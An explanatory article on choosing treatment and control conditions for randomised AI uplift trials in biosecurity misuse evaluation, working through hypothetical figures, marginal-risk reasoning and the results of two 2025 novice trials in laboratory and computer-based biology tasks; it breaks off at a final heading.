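# Choosing treatment and control conditions in AI uplift experiments

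## What an uplift experiment compares, and for which decision

An uplift experiment measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants the model, withhold it from the rest, set everyone the same task and compare the results. This design is a randomised controlled trial, which began in medicine as a way to test whether treatments work and was later adopted by economists and other social scientists. Researchers have since used it to study AI in education, software development, legal work and political persuasion. In AI safety, they mainly use it to study misuse, testing whether a model would help people with little training do work in biology or computer intrusion that would otherwise take an expert.

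Uplift is the difference in performance between the people who have the model and the people in the comparison group. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study based on interviews with 16 people who run such experiments, that not every trial finds a gain. The results also matter outside research. The EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, and several developers have tied their own safety rules to evaluation results.

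### Why benchmarks are not enough

The usual way to examine a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. For some years, models did worse than biologists on biology questions, so a developer could reasonably think that they would not help anyone much. That reasoning failed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes in a post by one of the people behind a large laboratory trial that benchmarks alone can no longer rule out the risk.

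A high benchmark score does not establish the risk either. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer and may lack the manual skill to carry out a right one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives these as possible reasons why strong scores did not translate into comparable success in the lab. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a related gap on computer-based problems, where models alone often did better than novices using the same kind of models. A score can also understate the risk, because most benchmarks record a single answer, whereas a person can return to a model for hours, correct course and check one model against another. Since nobody knows in advance whether a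 score will overstate or understate the risk, researchers have to test the person and the model together.

Time is a larger obstacle to running an uplift trial than money. Four people worked for more than a year on the 2025 laboratory trial run by the research group Active Site, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. By METR's figures, the trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million).

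### What random assignment does

An uplift experiment randomly assigns participants to a treatment arm, which has access to the model, or a control arm, which does not. Random assignment makes the arms roughly similar in skill, motivation and prior knowledge, including traits that nobody thought to measure, and the balance tends to improve as the arms grow. If the results then differ by more than chance would explain, access to the model is the likely cause. Comparing people who already use AI with people who do not would mix the effect of the model with other differences, because the users might be keener, younger or better at the task to begin with.

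The Active Site trial followed this procedure closely. All 153 participants, who had almost no laboratory experience, took the same four-hour course in using AI before anyone knew which arm they would join. An independent statistician then assigned them using numbers from a public randomness source at preregistered times, so nobody could steer promising students into either arm. Of the participants, 77 were assigned AI models and the web, and 76 the web alone. Two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed them across arms, so the assessors did not know whose work they were grading. The participants did know whether they had AI models. Zhang and colleagues note that no placebo exists for an AI model, so some of any measured effect may come from what people expect of AI.

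### Uplift as a formula

Statisticians describe such a trial by imagining two results for every participant. Let Y be the result on the task, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Y(treatment) is the result a person would get with the model, and Y(control) is the result the same person would get under the control condition. Uplift is then

**U = E[Y(treatment)] − E[Y(control)]**

where E means the expected value, that is, the average over the population the participants come from. Because Y is either 1 or 0, each average is just the share of people who would succeed. A researcher never sees both results for one person, since nobody can do the trial for the first time twice. Random assignment gets round this for the group, though not for the individual: the success rate in the treatment arm estimates the first term, and the success rate in the control arm estimates the second. The price is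 that U is an average. It can hide a few people who gain a great deal, and in misuse those few may be the ones who matter.

In a hypothetical trial, 10% of people succeed in the control arm, where they may use the web but no AI, and 20% succeed in the treatment arm, where they also have a new model without safeguards. The uplift is U = 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, or ten percentage points, so ten more people in every hundred succeed. The same result can be expressed as a risk ratio, the success rate in the treatment arm divided by the rate in the control arm. The ratio is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2, so the model doubles the chance of success. ("Risk" is a term from epidemiology that here means only the probability of the outcome.)

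Depending on the starting rate, a large ratio can go with a small difference, and vice versa. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate but adds only one success per hundred people, while a rise from 80% to 90% adds ten per hundred with a ratio of only 1.125. The difference is more useful for estimating how many more attempts would succeed. The ratio is more convenient for comparing tasks of unequal difficulty, but it is unstable when successes are rare. On the main outcome of the Active Site trial, 4 of 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. The success rate was therefore about a fifth lower with AI, but the groups differed by only one success.

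A small trial can easily miss a large effect, even a doubling of the success rate. With 75 people in each arm, the invented rates of 10% and 20% would produce seven or eight successes in one arm and fifteen in the other. A simple 95% confidence interval around the ten-point difference would run from about −1 to 21 points, which includes zero.

The model appears in only one of the formula's two terms, so uplift is not a property of the model. If people in the control arm had an older AI model and 15% of them succeeded, uplift would fall from ten points to five and the ratio from 2 to about 1.3, with no change in the new model or the people using it. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the same point about studies of AI coding assistants. Programmers had automatic code completion long before these assistants, so the measured benefit depends on whether the control group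 keeps it.

### From uplift to marginal risk

The habit of asking "compared with what?" entered AI policy largely through a debate about open-weight models, whose weights (the numerical parameters produced by training) anyone can download. In early 2024, as the US government was preparing a report on these models' benefits and risks, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that much of the disagreement came from leaving the comparison unstated. Some researchers were alarmed that an open model could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Both claims could be true, but neither measured what releasing the model would add.

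Kapoor and colleagues used the term marginal risk for the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing resources, whether closed models or older technology such as web search. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers had already recommended comparing models with both kinds of resource, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University. Kapoor and colleagues turned this recommendation into six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how easily new defences could meet it, and states the remaining uncertainty. They checked seven earlier misuse analyses against these steps and found six incomplete. They also provisionally judged that, for the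 models of early 2024, marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent.

In a simplified form of this calculation, expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. An uplift experiment helps estimate the chance of success. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 people a year attempt something and the model raises their success rate from 10% to 20%. Expected successes rise from 5 to 10. If the model's availability also leads another 30 people to try, expected successes rise to 16, but a trial with recruited volunteers would not reveal the extra attempts. Trials also usually omit some obstacles. Hong and colleagues left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which could stop a person whom the model had otherwise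 helped. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) addresses the wider problem by first estimating the risk without AI, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then adding the model's effect.

"Existing resources" have become harder to define since 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reserves special attention in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) for models that do more than match the effectiveness of existing tools, but those tools now include other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. (A baseline is a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time, while a control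 arm is the group of people used for comparison within one study.) *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds that companies share no common baseline.

When the baseline moves with each release, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time, and five successive models each raise that rate by two percentage points over the model before. The rate reaches 20%, though each comparison shows an increase of only two points. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but they found at least six companies whose safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided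 that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. A developer who reports marginal risk should therefore also track total risk.

### Naming the decision

A designer should decide what the result will be used for before choosing the treatment and control conditions. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer conventions on this and thought the comparison should match the threshold or decision at stake. There is no standard yet for which pair of conditions to use for each decision. The pairs below are based on what each decision would change for someone intent on misuse.

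| Decision | Treatment arm has | Control arm has | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model with safeguards | The model as released, with its refusals and filters | What people can already use, including AI models on the market | What this release adds while the safeguards stay in place |
| Release the weights | The model without safeguards | The web without AI; in a further arm, the best open-weight models already available | The total help from AI, and the part this release adds |
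| When to start building safeguards | The newest model without safeguards | The web without AI, on the same terms in every trial | How close models are to giving help that would call for safeguards |
| Forecast the risk if safeguards fail | The model without safeguards, with practised users | What people would have without this model; in a further arm, the safeguarded model | The help people would get after a failure, and how much of it the safeguards had held back |

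The hypothetical trial with results of 10% and 20% suits the decision about when to start building safeguards. Its ten-point difference doesn't measure the risk of releasing the model with safeguards, because no participant encountered a refusal or a filter. Likewise, finding no uplift in a test of only the safeguarded model doesn't show that the underlying model is harmless.

Releasing a model's weights calls for a stricter comparison because it is irreversible. Kapoor and colleagues observe that users can retrain an open model to drop its safeguards and that the developer cannot recall the copies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be informative, but warns against making an open release depend on that comparison, since each release would raise the baseline for judging the next.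 This is the reason to keep a control arm without AI alongside the one with existing open models. Even well-chosen controls do not settle whether to release the weights, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework has no method for weighing the benefits of a release against its marginal risk.

METR distinguishes the point at which a company should start developing safeguards from the point at which they must work reliably. Recent filters for chemical and biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show it needs protection now will start too late. The result that triggers development should therefore be lower than the one that makes protection mandatory. For models that a company can still restrict after release, METR proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, with benchmarks covering the releases in between. This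 schedule relies on the company being able to tighten its safeguards if a later trial shows greater risk, so it does not suit a model whose weights are already public.

### Whether the result bears on the decision

A trial can fail to measure what it was meant to measure even when its treatment and control arms seem well chosen. Paskov and colleagues group these failures by three kinds of validity, a scheme long used in social science.

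*Construct validity* is how well the parts of an experiment match the ideas they represent. A control arm without AI is a poor representation of "existing resources" if most people with a web browser also use a chatbot. Tasks can be a poor match too, because researchers have to pick one route to a harmful outcome, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

*Internal validity* is the extent to which a trial shows that the model caused the difference between the arms. It is weaker if someone in the control arm secretly uses AI, or if an update reaches only some participants in the treatment arm.

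*External validity* is the extent to which a sound result applies to other people, settings and times. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they study students and professionals instead, whose motives and patience differ from attackers'.

Improving one of these often worsens another. A short supervised session keeps AI away from the control arm but doesn't resemble a real project. Having participants work for months in their ordinary surroundings is more realistic but makes compliance much harder to enforce.

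Time is the hardest part of external validity for anyone deciding about a release. An expert from an independent research institution, interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, complained that readers confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it some years after a model's launch, once they had become much better at it. A trial measures how well people use the model now, but safety decisions often depend on how well they would use it later. An interviewee from an AI company gave the example of a complete beginner who gets little from a model today but might succeed with it after six months of learning to use such tools. Other developers may also build software around a model that makes it more useful than it was during the trial. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case.

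Newer models are a separate source of drift, which a trial of an old model cannot capture. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined transcripts from the Active Site trial and found that the mid-2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Measuring the uplift from better models therefore requires a new trial. Uplift from the same model would also change as people got better at using it. To forecast that change over the years after a release, a designer can give participants more training and practice, but must then report the result as uplift for practised users, not for the public as it is today. This forecast matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw them when people learn to use them better.

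## Two trials of novices that reached different results

In 2025 two research teams compared novices who had the web and leading AI models with novices who had only the web, and both published in February 2026. In the Active Site trial, held in a working biology laboratory, the models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The other study came from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Its participants worked on written and computer-based biology problems, and those with AI got several times as many right.

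### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Active Site trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biology-related fields, a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours in the laboratory for anyone who attended them all.

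The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, a stand-in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three. The researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected and used low-risk materials so that nobody's work could yield a dangerous product.

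Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find their own methods, work out what the equipment was for and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. People in the control arm could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but not post questions or send messages, and the researchers blocked AI tools. People in the treatment arm had the same web access plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

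| Task | Success with the web alone | Success with the web and AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

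The interval around the main result runs from a ratio of 0.24, which would mean that AI cut the success rate by about three quarters, to 2.62, which would mean that AI more than doubled it. Every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect.

Cell culture came closest to showing a clear gain from AI. If AI made no difference, a gap in its favour at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the researchers' 5% threshold. This intention-to-treat analysis counted everyone in their assigned arm, including 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025).

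The result for regular attenders deserves less weight than its P value suggests. Access to AI might affect attendance, and if it does, excluding people who didn't attend regularly undoes some of the balance created by random assignment. This is probably a small problem here, since 64 people in each arm met the attendance rule. A more serious problem is that the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one result would be significant at the 5% level.

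Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. A larger share of the treatment arm than of the control arm reached 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, lists 17 steps, with the treatment arm ahead at 16.) This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so an early lead is counted repeatedly. Some early steps also required only starting the task or requesting materials. A statistical model based on the furthest step each person reached avoids the repeated counting. It gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

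To get one estimate from sparse data, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill, and it uses data from tasks with many successes to improve the estimates for tasks with few. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and the data, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range. For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, because it also draws on the individual tasks, most of which went better with AI.

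The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main outcome they had registered in advance, but it is still the best single summary of the results. For similar novices using mid-2025 models, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a gain of much more than two and a half times is unlikely.

### Too few successes to measure

Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the treatment arm to complete the core sequence. They calculated that 75 people in each arm would give the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence.

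With successes this rare, the trial's statistical power was low: it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Odds are successes divided by failures, so doubling the control arm's odds would raise its success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%.

The pilot figures were almost exact for cell culture without AI (53% expected, 55% observed) but far too high for cloning (58.5% expected, 18% observed) and virus production (42% expected, 12% observed). The main outcome required success at all three core tasks, so those two shortfalls compounded. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could substantially change a result like this. For instance, two more finishers in the treatment arm would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

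An outcome that requires success at every step is close to the threat, since someone who fails at any step fails to build the virus. But a trial of novices produces the least information about this outcome. Results for single tasks are more precise but harder to interpret, because participants chose what to work on and could begin virus production only after progress with cell culture. A group's lead in virus production may therefore come partly from its earlier lead in cell culture.

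### What forecasters had expected

Forecasters, like the trial's designers, expected more than the trial found. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before anyone knew the results, to predict the share of each arm that would complete the core sequence. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

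The 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell in between. These groups are small, so the differences between them could be due to chance, although the same order appeared in more than three quarters of the researchers' random resamplings.

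The virologists mainly overestimated how well novices would do without AI, rather than how much AI would help. They thought that about three novices in ten would succeed with the web alone, more than four times the actual share. Their medians imply that AI would add 10 percentage points, less than the 15 implied by the medians of the whole sample. Novices' ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement, and METR counts an estimate of it among the trial's most useful results. Readers can use that estimate as a baseline if, for example, a later trial finds that AI adds 15 percentage points.

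Learning the results only slightly changed the forecasters' views of the wider danger. Initially, their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage was 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked how a larger effect would change forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk. The median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the estimated risk, which suggests that forecasters saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. They did not expect such a gain soon. Their median forecast for the treatment arm was 7% in a 2026 repeat and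 11% in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts may be too low, since AI progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

### Biology problems at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight benchmarks. Six contained short-answer or multiple-choice questions, such as why a virology experiment had gone wrong. The other two were longer. One was a set of coding tasks, including one with a simulated laboratory robot, and the other was a six-part virology design exercise. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most of the multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the design exercise. Participants recorded their best answer and their confidence in it every half hour, and could stop once they were making no progress.

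The study had two cohorts. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology or film, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each alternated between conditions, using AI on one task and only the web on the next. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience attempted the longer tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this cohort to a single condition, and most completed only one task.

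Alternating has a clear advantage in a small study because each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in ability between people largely cancel out. But people remember what they learn. Someone who learns a concept from an AI model on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, when they are allowed only the web, and this would make the measured uplift too small. Participants also knew when they had AI and may have tried less hard without it, which would make the measured uplift too large. The order of the conditions was also fixed, not random.

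Results on six of the eight benchmarks depend on only ten people. Asking them more questions measures more precisely how these ten do with and without AI, but not how much other people would differ from them. The other 47 people each worked in only one condition, which avoided any carry-over, but with only about 15 people on each task, a few strong programmers in one group could noticeably shift the result.

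Across all the tasks, the odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The share of right answers was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, a risk ratio of about 3.5 and a difference of about 12 percentage points.

The gains on some benchmarks were larger. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting questions on which o3 had outscored most expert virologists, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. It rose from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about working with human pathogens, and from 16.7% to 77.8% on one of the coding tasks. The multiple-choice scoring required participants to pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones, but participants with AI also scored higher at every checkpoint even when partly correct answers received credit.

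Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. The comparison was unequal because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on the virology and pathogen questions.

AI did not improve scores on the design exercise. Participants with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI did not help because they had given every participant the key published paper. Finding the right source is a large part of such a problem, and participants in both conditions only had to interpret the one they were given. The researchers also left a required element out of the instructions for one part, so they had to grade that part on seven criteria instead of ten. This mistake mostly affects the comparison with models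 working alone, because all the participants received the same instructions.

The researchers list several other limitations. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it and it had no significant effect on the results. A few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of them. They could see every request made through their own platform but could not rule out AI use elsewhere. They thought it unlikely because most of the people answering written questions were on-site staff paid by the hour, with no reward for a high score. Participants also reported their own backgrounds, and at least one supposed novice, working without AI, mentioned drawing on past laboratory work.

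### Many differences at once

Both studies gave novices several leading models and compared them with people using the web. Nearly everything else differed.

| | Active Site trial (Hong and colleagues) | Scale AI and SecureBio study (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57: 10 mostly from non-scientific fields, 47 with technical backgrounds |
| Assignment | Random, one arm throughout | 10 alternated between conditions; 47 stayed in one |
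| Task | Hands-on laboratory work | Written questions, coding and a design exercise |
| Hours | Up to 156 over eight weeks | Up to 1.5 to 13 per task |
| Models | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Models from the same three companies, and others |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Safeguards in place |
| Training in AI use | Four-hour course for both arms | No course reported; some people had experience of testing or prompting models |
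| Control | Web without AI; no posting or messaging | Web without AI |
| Main measure | Success at all three core tasks | Accuracy across all tasks |
| Main result | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure, since the 0.79 describes a chain of three tasks and the 4.16 describes single problems. A closer comparison is between the Active Site trial's pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task, 1.42, and the other study's risk ratio of about 3.5. With a baseline accuracy of 5%, the interval around 3.5 runs from roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which just overlaps the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 around 1.42. A real difference is still likely, but it is much smaller than the gap between 0.79 and 4.16.

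Different success rates without AI exaggerate the remaining difference between the trials' results. In cell culture, 55% of participants succeeded without AI, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded about 1.8. If only 5% had succeeded without AI, the ratio could have been as high as 20.

The Active Site trial found less uplift even though the safety classifiers were switched off and everyone was given a course in using AI. Both should have raised uplift, so these differences can be set aside as explanations. The models are also unlikely to explain the gap, since participants in both studies could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The remaining possible explanations are the type of task, the hours, the participants and their experience with AI, and the design of the comparison. All of these changed together, so the published results can't be used to calculate how much each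 contributed.

The type of task is one of the most likely explanations for the different results. A model can write a complete answer to a written question, and the person need only recognise it and submit it. In a laboratory, a person with correct advice still has to carry it out by hand, judge whether the cells look healthy and notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they may have needed to see how things are done.

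Manual skill cannot fully explain the results. If it did, AI would have helped least with the most manual work and most with planning. In the Active Site trial, the clearest gain came in cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling. There was no gain in cloning, where choosing the right DNA fragments and materials resembles a written problem. Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that the models often supplied wrong sequences and materials for cloning. Rodriguez and colleagues later found the same kind of mistake in the transcripts.

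The written tasks also gave mixed results. A written format is not enough to produce uplift, since AI gave no advantage in the design exercise when everyone had the key source. How much AI helps with a written task therefore depends partly on how much people without it have to find out for themselves.

A single trial could separate bad advice from poor execution. Researchers would give similar novices the same training and hours, and randomly assign them to a written or physical version of each task, with or without access to the same AI models. If AI helped people choose the right materials on paper but not complete the work in the lab, the barrier would be execution. If people with AI also chose the wrong materials on paper, the barrier would be the model's advice or their ability to get good advice from it.

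## Choosing what the control group may use

Both 2025 trials gave the control group the web without AI. Paskov and colleagues found that some trials limit the control group to basic web search or other tools without AI, while others let its members consult human experts or use different software. This choice can change the measured uplift severalfold, even when the model stays the same.

In the hypothetical trial, 10% of people succeed with the web alone and 20% succeed when they also have a new model. Suppose the researchers add two more control arms. People in one work only from what they already know, and 2% of them succeed. People in the other get the web plus an open-weight model that anyone can already download, and 16% of them succeed. People in the treatment arm may use the open-weight model too, but suppose it makes no difference to them, so their success rate stays at 20%.

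| Control arm has | Success in control arm | Success in treatment arm | Uplift | Risk ratio | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resources | 2% | 20% | 18 points | 10 | What the web and AI together add to people's own knowledge |
| The web | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 | What AI adds to the web |
| The web and an existing open-weight model | 16% | 20% | 4 points | 1.25 | What the new model adds to AI that people already have |

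All three results are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't work out the others. A reader who has all four success rates can split the total gain into parts. The web adds 8 percentage points over prior knowledge alone, the open-weight model adds another 6, and the new model adds the last 4. The ratios for these steps multiply to give the total ratio (5 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 10).

The tenfold ratio is the least reliable of these measures, although it sounds the most alarming. With 100 people in each arm, only two of those without resources would succeed. One more success among them would cut the ratio from 10 to about 6.7, and one fewer would raise it to 20, while the difference in success rates would stay between 17 and 19 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 2.4 to 42. If nobody in the control arm succeeded, the ratio would be undefined. Researchers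 can also raise the ratio by taking tools away from the control arm. A claim that a model makes people ten times as likely to succeed is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate of people who didn't have the model.

### No resources, or only the web

A control arm with no resources helps researchers check how hard the task is and how much participants already know. If 30% of supposed novices succeeded from memory, the task would be too easy or the researchers would have recruited the wrong people. But this arm is a poor baseline for estimating misuse risk, because a person planning an attack can use the web. In the example, 8 of the 18 points come from the web, so crediting the model with all 18 would nearly double the estimate of its contribution. Neither of the 2025 trials had such an arm. For written tasks, a short test without resources, taken by everyone before assignment,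 would provide much of the same information without requiring a separate arm.

An internet-only control is better for measuring how much AI in general has added to people's abilities. It has also been close to the standard definition of uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, quotes a definition that compares access to a model with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". That definition is now dated, since many people's usual tools include AI.

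It is misleading to treat the internet-only result as the effect of releasing one model. In the example, AI adds 10 points over the web alone, but withholding the new model would prevent only 4 of them, because people could still download the older one.

An internet-only control may also offer people less than the real web does. In the Active Site trial, for example, participants could not ask strangers online for help. If such help matters, the control group's success rate was too low and the measured uplift too high. Control group members who use AI despite the rules have the opposite effect, making the measured uplift too low.

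### The web as it was before capable AI

One way to deal with a changing web is to fix the comparison at a date before AI could help much. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, that it measures uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. However, it describes no group limited to those tools. The closest group in its trials had the internet but no AI model.

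A 2023-level control would show how much people's abilities have risen since then, which makes it useful for tracking total risk over several years. But it would be hard to build. Researchers could give participants an archived copy of the web, or a search tool that leaves out newer pages, but could not remove what they have learned since 2023, including from AI.

The larger problem is that other things have changed besides AI. Suppose people succeed 8% of the time with the web of 2023, 10% with today's web without AI, and 20% with today's web and the new model. The treatment arm would then score 12 points above the frozen control, but two of those points would come from newer papers, videos and other non-AI resources. Giving the treatment arm the frozen web as well would remove this error, but the researchers would then have to stop the model from searching the live web, which would make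 it less useful than it is in practice.

For most purposes, an internet-only control, with a new control group in each trial, is easier to set up and interpret. This control changes as the web does, but both arms of a trial have access to the same web on the same dates.

### An AI model that people already have

Giving the control group an existing model most closely matches a release decision. That model should be the best one people could still use if the developer withheld the new one. A weaker model makes the new one look more dangerous. If the researchers in the example had chosen an open-weight model with which only 13% succeeded, the uplift would have been 7 points instead of 4. McCaslin and colleagues cite a case in which companies made their models look better on benchmarks by comparing them with competitors' outdated scores. In a misuse test, a developer that wants to appear safe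 has the opposite incentive, to pick the strongest comparison model available, even one that few people can use.

An open-weight model belongs in this control arm because its developer can't recall it. A hosted model, which people can use only through the developer's own service, is different because its developer can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards. If two companies each justify a release by pointing to the other's hosted model, neither takes responsibility for a risk that both could reduce.

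The main practical difficulty is that a small gain takes a very large trial to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the example would need roughly these numbers:

| Comparison | Difference | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| No resources against the new model (2% and 20%) | 18 points | 45 |
| The web against the new model (10% and 20%) | 10 points | 200 |
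| The web and an open-weight model against the new model (16% and 20%) | 4 points | 1,440 |

The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial of typical size would probably find no significant difference between the new model and the open-weight one, even if the new model added four points. A developer shouldn't present that result as evidence that the release adds nothing. Grading the quality of people's work, as well as whether they succeeded, can provide more information from each participant.

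### The treatment arm should keep what the control arm has

People can still use the web and older models after a new model is released, so the treatment arm should have everything the control arm has, plus the model under test. Researchers call such arms nested. The Active Site trial followed this rule by giving both arms the same web access.

If the treatment arm lacks a tool that the control arm has, the trial measures the effect of replacing one tool with another, not of adding one. Suppose 10% of people succeed with only the web, 14% with only the new model, and 20% with both. A trial that compares the model-only and web-only arms would find a gain of 4 points, although adding the model to the web raises the success rate by 10.

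The measured uplift can even be negative. Suppose the treatment arm gets the new model with its safeguards on, and no other AI, while the control arm gets an open-weight model without safeguards. If 13% succeed in the treatment arm and 16% in the control arm, the new model appears to reduce success by 3 percentage points. Outside the trial, anyone the new model refused could use the open-weight one instead, so releasing the new model would not lower success rates as this result suggests.

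People in a nested treatment arm can still do worse than the control arm, because they may spend hours following a model's bad advice when they could have been watching a good video. That loss is an effect of having the model, so researchers should report it. Nesting removes only the losses that researchers create by taking other tools away.

The same rule applies to how well the tools are set up. If the treatment group gets a polished product with web search, while the control group gets a bare open-weight model that people have to run themselves, part of the difference in results comes from the software around the models. For a release decision, the control group should have the existing model in the best form that people can readily get.

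### Anthropic's protocol trials

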